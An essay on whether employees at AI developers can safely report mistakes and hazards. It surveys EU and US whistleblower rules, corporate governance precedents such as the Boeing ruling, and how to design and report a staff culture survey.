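Many people at AI developers criticise their employers in public, and it is hard to imagine a Transocean driller doing the same. Lawfare reported that when Jan Leike resigned as a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its work on making AI behave as intended, moved there a few months later, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI. Leaving OpenAI evidently did not ruin either man's career, but both were prominent enough that a rival would want them. A junior engineer, or one whose visa depends on his job, might not expect a rival to hire him so readily.

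Criticism from people who have resigned is also weak evidence of whether it was safe to speak before they left. Criticism from current staff is better evidence. On 10 September 2026 Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone. Korbak wrote the next day, "I’m quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Posts like these show that OpenAI tolerated much open criticism, at least for a time.

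The existence of public critics doesn't show that employees who kept quiet were unafraid. Suppose 1,000 employees have a serious concern, and 5% of those who are not afraid will express it publicly. There will be 50 public critics if nobody is afraid, and 30 if 400 people are afraid and say nothing. An outsider who sees a few dozen critics can't tell which situation the company is in without knowing how many people would have spoken if they felt safe. Silence can also mean that a person is content, prefers to argue in private or thinks his colleagues are exaggerating.

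Less than three weeks after Korbak's post, the press reported that OpenAI had fired him, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with their concerns, and the timing alone does not prove otherwise. But a colleague who had taken Korbak's post as a sign that it was safe to speak would now have a reason to reconsider.

The case also suggests that stating an opinion and disclosing information carry different risks. An employee can say that AI may kill everyone without revealing anything about his employer's systems. But to report a specific hazard to an outside evaluator, he usually has to describe what a model did and which safeguard failed, details the company is likely to consider confidential.

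## Who would run and read a culture survey at an AI developer

Outsiders can't tell whether staff at AI developers would report their own mistakes, but any developer could ask its staff at any time. Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to ask and who sees the answers, though European and American rules have begun to affect both decisions.

### The EU's code of practice

The rule closest to the question is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out one way for makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to meet their extra duties under the EU's AI Act. These duties apply to companies whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In Measure 8.3 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the measure lists seven example indicators. The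 fourth is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and understand the company's framework document, which describes how it manages these risks.

The survey is only an example. The indicators are joined by "and/or", so a signatory could keep its promise without ever surveying anyone by relying on other indicators, such as active use of its reporting channels or a yearly reminder of its whistleblower policy.

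A company with frightened staff could also meet the survey indicator. In Boeing's 2016 survey, most respondents were comfortable going to their managers, but 29% worried about the consequences of reporting. A developer could ask whether staff are comfortable going to their managers, leave out the question about consequences, and still have a survey that fits the Code. The indicator also covers raising concerns about risks, not admitting errors, so a survey based on it could miss the fear that Lloyd's Register found on the Deepwater Horizon.

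In the Code's recitals, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassures companies that report incidents to the authorities. An engineer who tells his manager about his own mistake gets no similar assurance, because the Code's indicator on retaliation covers people who give authorities information about systemic risks.

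The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. The AI Act binds all of them, so a company that doesn't sign must prove another way that it meets the same duties. The chairs who led the drafting assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

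The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could probably obtain the results of a survey that a company had already run. Under the Code, signatories keep records of their models, tests and safety measures, which the Office can request. The list doesn't include surveys, but it does include the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in a company's handling of systemic risk. The law is broader. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. A company that cited its survey as proof of a healthy culture could hardly argue that the results were irrelevant. But this is a power to request information, so the Commission probably couldn't use it to force a company to run a survey.

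Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had this power and the power to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and noted that the Commission had promised signatories more trust and fewer information requests. The unit might reasonably examine dangerous models before asking for a staff survey. Even if it did ask for one, the public would probably not see the results, because the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what signatories send.

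### What developers publish

Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on particular models, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. These summaries don't have to include survey results. An outline for the frameworks by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a heading for risk culture, where a developer could describe a survey. But if the developer wrote only that it surveys staff regularly, readers would not learn how many were afraid to report problems.

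It is unclear whether any large developer asks its staff about fear of reporting. If one does, no rule described here requires it to publish the answers.

Developers have disclosed more about their channels for concerns. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a published whistleblowing policy. *Call on AI Companies*, an older campaign post, said OpenAI was the only major developer to have published such a policy, though others may have done so since. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that staff could anonymously tell a designated officer about possible breaches, and that there would be a way for complaints about that officer to reach the board. Such promises are useful, but staff may distrust a channel even if its rules are good.

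Outside graders mostly have to judge companies' promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on subjects including governance and accountability. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and four companies failed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades are based on public data and information from the companies. They can help readers compare what companies disclose, but they can't show how many employees believe their employer's assurances. The graders could encourage better evidence by giving credit for publishing a proper survey, even if its results were bad.

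### Laws on who hears a concern

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to share some employees' concerns with their officers and directors. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, certain employees must be able to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation, so it needs some way to reply to a person whose name it doesn't know, such as a numbered case on a website. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with anyone the report accuses.

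These employees are also protected from reprisal if they raise such concerns with a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, California's Attorney General or a federal authority. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors, who often test models for dangers, do not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

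Other employees can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower rules. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company much more.

SB 53 protects people who reveal a danger, but it does little for employees who report their own mistakes. Suppose an engineer admits that he left a test environment connected to the internet, and the company fires him. His mistake may fall far below the law's catastrophic threshold. Even if it meets the threshold, the company can defend itself by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him for legitimate reasons had he not reported anything. It could argue that the mistake was the reason.

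It can also be hard to tell which developers SB 53 covers, because it applies only to those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met both this threshold and the revenue threshold. By July METR (2026) also counted Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers subject to SB 53 and similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works.

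| Law | Status | Who can hear a protected concern |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the state Attorney General, federal authorities |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No provisions of its own; the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| SB 315, Illinois | Channels from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Much as in California, plus the state's emergency management agency |
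| EU whistleblower rules | Apply to AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026 | The company, the AI Office and national authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Still a proposal in August 2026 | Managers and the federal government, including Congress |

IAPP's *The New Frontier* reports that New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York law has no whistleblower provisions. This may matter less than it seems, because New York's general law already protects people who report serious dangers that are not illegal. The same law firm presents Illinois's reporting channel as stronger than California's, but California's SB 53 already includes the same monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. The more important addition in Illinois is a yearly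 outside audit.

The EU's AI Office has an online tool for reporting possible breaches that people learn of through their work. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office is supposed to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to describe its follow-up within three months. However, AIWI explains that protection from reprisal depends on having a contract under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could send the Office a report, but European law probably wouldn't help him if his employer found out and fired him.

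The proposed federal law, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would close several of these gaps. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that would also cover contractors. A House discussion draft from the same month, the Office of Representative Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on retaliation.

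None of these laws requires a survey, and a reporting channel can't replace one, because only a survey can count the people who noticed a problem and kept quiet. If 50 employees said in a survey that they had noticed a serious danger in the past year, and the directors had seen only five reports, the directors would know to ask about the difference. Some of the 50 may have noticed the same danger or told their managers, but without the survey the directors might assume that the five reports covered everything.

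The public will soon have a similar problem. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires California's Attorney General to publish, every year from January 2027, anonymised totals of the reports received from these employees. A low total could mean that developers are safe, that staff use internal channels, or that staff are afraid to report.

### Anthropic's listing and the Boeing ruling

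Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, which made it subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the act, a listed company's audit committee must set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to raise concerns about accounting and auditing. This requirement doesn't cover concerns about AI models, though a company could use the same system for both.

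The Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that a safeguard worked and an engineer reasonably believed this was false, the Act might protect his report to a manager, even if the danger fell well below SB 53's threshold. Listing may therefore indirectly protect employees who raise some safety concerns, because the company now makes more formal statements that could prove false.

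A stock market listing doesn't oblige Anthropic to publish a culture survey. American rules require a listed company to describe its workforce in its annual report, including the measures its managers focus on, if these matter to investors. A company might have to disclose fear of reporting if its managers treated it as an important measure, but it would have nothing to disclose if it never asked employees about it. Employees who own shares might also worry that a bad result would lower their value.

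Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law already required its directors to oversee the company's main risks, whether or not it was listed. Liability is hard to establish because shareholders must show that directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system or had one and knowingly ignored its warnings.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let shareholders proceed with such a claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss it regularly, and that managers had no duty to pass employees' safety complaints to the directors. Zurn had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish them. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson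 for the group of staff it had surveyed in 2016.

The risk that its models cause serious harm is plausibly as central to an AI developer as the risk of crashes is to Boeing. Receiving regular survey results would help a board show that it had a reporting system. But shareholders could use the results against directors who did nothing, so a board should commission a survey only if it intends to act on what it learns.

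A company could still keep bad results from its directors. Since 2025, Delaware law has largely limited the internal records shareholders can request to formal ones, such as minutes and material for board decisions, so a survey that stayed with the personnel department would be harder for them to obtain. A rule that the board must see the results would remove the temptation to keep them from directors.

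### What each reader could do

Personnel staff run most companies' employee surveys, so they would be the obvious choice to run this one. They can compare teams, look into a manager whose staff keep leaving and rewrite disciplinary rules. But they may have helped carry out the dismissals that frightened people, and they work for executives whom a bad result could embarrass. They could easily treat fear as poor morale and offer a course on speaking up.

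Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, a large signatory is expected to have a senior executive who monitors systemic risk and is not also responsible for research or products. This person would be a better candidate because they would lose less than the head of research if a survey showed that researchers were hiding mistakes. They would still report to the chief executive, so an outside firm should probably collect the answers.

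Executives can act fastest on the results. They can promise that nobody will lose pay or shares for reporting an honest mistake, and they can delay a model while someone examines a concern. They also have the strongest reasons to discount some answers. Protecting an engineer who admits a small error is easy, but if staff are afraid to oppose a release date, the executives who set the date are partly responsible for that fear. They may prefer to read such answers as a sign that staff don't understand the business.

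The board can question the chief executive, order an outside investigation and tie executives' pay to how they respond. Transocean's directors withheld bonuses after the deaths of 2009, so boards sometimes use their power over pay. But directors meet only occasionally and mostly see what executives choose to show them. If they read that 90% of staff are comfortable raising concerns, they have little reason to ask about the other 10%, or whether the survey included questions about consequences.

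An outside auditor could check the survey answers against records, for example by finding out whether people who reported mistakes in the past year still had their jobs, their shares and access to the same models. The Illinois audits won't necessarily do this. METR explains that the audits test whether a developer followed the required procedures and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. If the framework promised a yearly survey, the auditor could check that the company ran one, but might consider the level of fear outside its task. Det Norske Veritas took a similarly narrow view of its audit of Transocean.

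Regulators have more power, but fear of reporting is not in itself a violation. The AI Office could raise a bad result in a dialogue with a company, and Christoph notes that the Commission can make a company's promises to address a systemic risk legally binding. California's officials have less power. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. A regulator might also worry that a harsh response to an honest survey would discourage other companies from running one.

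The public includes researchers deciding where to work, and developers compete hard to hire them. A researcher who learned that half of one company's safety staff were afraid to report mistakes could go elsewhere, and executives would notice. But if only one company published its results, readers might conclude that it was worse than competitors that hadn't. Developers could largely avoid this if several of them asked the same questions in the same month. Norway's offshore survey avoids it by covering the whole industry.

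These readers don't all need the same report. The outside firm could keep the original comments, give each team's results to a committee of the board, and send the regulator the same document that day, as the overseer did at Millstone. The public could see the response rate and the company-wide results for each question. The company would still have to trust the regulator with unflattering figures, but it couldn't soften them before the regulator saw them.

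### How averages and privacy rules hide small teams

Even a diligent reader can miss a serious problem in company-wide figures. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, including a 30-person safety team, and 10% of staff in every part of the company are afraid to report their mistakes. Then the company fires a safety researcher in a way his colleagues think unfair, and everyone in the team becomes afraid. The number of frightened people in the team rises from three to 30, but the company-wide total rises only from 300 to 327, or from 10% to 10.9% of staff.

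The change in the company's figure is the team's share of all staff multiplied by the change within the team, which here is 1% × 90 points, or 0.9 points. Even if nobody in the company had been afraid before, the average would rise by only one point. If 70% of staff answered each survey, chance alone could easily move the result that much from one year to the next. The directors would see a stable figure while the people most likely to notice a dangerous model had stopped admitting their mistakes.

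The obvious remedy is to report each team separately, but this conflicts with anonymity. Companies often withhold results for groups with too few answers, so that managers can't guess who wrote what. If the minimum is ten answers, a 20-person team with a 40% response rate would have its results withheld, because it would need at least 50%. Norway's offshore regulator requires 25 answers before it gives a facility its own report. Under that rule, even the 30-person safety team would need an 83% response rate.

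If fear makes people less willing to answer, frightened teams are especially likely to be left out of the report. Suppose 80% of people respond in a team where nobody is afraid, and 40% in a team where everyone is. If each team has 20 members, the first returns 16 answers and appears in the report, while the second returns eight, too few to be included. A director who reads only the published results would see the healthier teams.

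A minimum group size doesn't fully protect people either. If all ten respondents in a team say they are afraid, their manager knows how each of them answered. A manager can also work out a hidden team's results by subtraction. Suppose the report shows 60 answers for a division, 20 of them from people who are afraid, and 52 answers for its other teams, 13 of them from people who are afraid. The hidden team must have given eight answers, seven of them from people who are afraid. To prevent this, the company would have to hide a second team or leave out the division's total.

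A company can report response rates for every team, including those whose answers it withholds, since a team where 12 of 20 people did not reply is worth visiting. It can also combine similar teams, such as all those that test models for dangerous abilities, though this could make the effect of one bad manager harder to see. The most useful exception would be to let the outside firm examine small groups and tell the board committee where to look, without giving numbers. Staff would need to know this before they answered, or the firm would be breaking its promise to them.

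### Questions that separate the kinds of reporting

A developer could start with the five questions below. They separate error reports, hazard reports and challenges to superiors, and distinguish fear of punishment from the belief that nobody will listen.

| Statement or question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1. If I made a mistake that weakened a safeguard on a model, and nobody else had noticed, I could report it without being punished. | Fear of error reports |
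| 2. If I saw a danger in a model that I had not caused, I could report it inside the company without harming my position. | Fear of hazard reports |
| 3. If I thought a model was unsafe to release, I could tell the executive responsible without harming my career. | Fear of upward challenge |
| 4. If I told that executive so, he or she would seriously consider my reasons before deciding. | Belief that speaking up is pointless |
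| 5. In the past 12 months, did you decide not to report a mistake of your own, a danger you had noticed or an objection to a senior decision? Answer for each, and give your main reason. | Actual silence and its causes |

Respondents to the first four should be able to choose "agree", "disagree", "neither" or "don't know", and the company should publish the share for each. Otherwise readers could count undecided staff as afraid, as the press may have done with the Deepwater Horizon's crew. A large "don't know" group would also matter, because staff who can't predict how the company would react may keep quiet.

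The first statement deliberately covers only one kind of mistake, whereas the Lloyd's Register question combined three. It includes the phrase "nobody else had noticed" because people have less choice about reporting a mistake that others have already seen. That phrase may also make the statement more uncomfortable to answer honestly, so this statement is the best candidate for randomised response if enough people take part.

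The reasons in the fifth question should include fear of punishment, wanting to protect a colleague, lack of time, thinking a report would change nothing, and assuming that someone else had reported the problem. Each calls for a different response. For example, a promise not to punish people who report would not reassure someone protecting a colleague unless it covered the colleague too. The survey should count the three kinds of silence separately, because a failure to object to a launch date is not evidence that people hide errors.

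A crew like the Deepwater Horizon's would probably answer the second statement favourably and the first and fourth unfavourably. A company that asked only the second, which is closest to the Code's wording, would think it had little to fix. At an AI developer, the third and fourth answers could instead be the worst, because engineers might readily admit mistakes to one another but hesitate to tell an executive that a model isn't ready.

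The questions still need a trial with perhaps a dozen employees, who should explain each one in their own words. An engineer may think a "safeguard" means the software that stops a chatbot from answering dangerous questions, while a security specialist may think it means the controls around a test environment. If half the staff have the wrong meaning in mind, the results will be precise but won't answer the question the company meant to ask.
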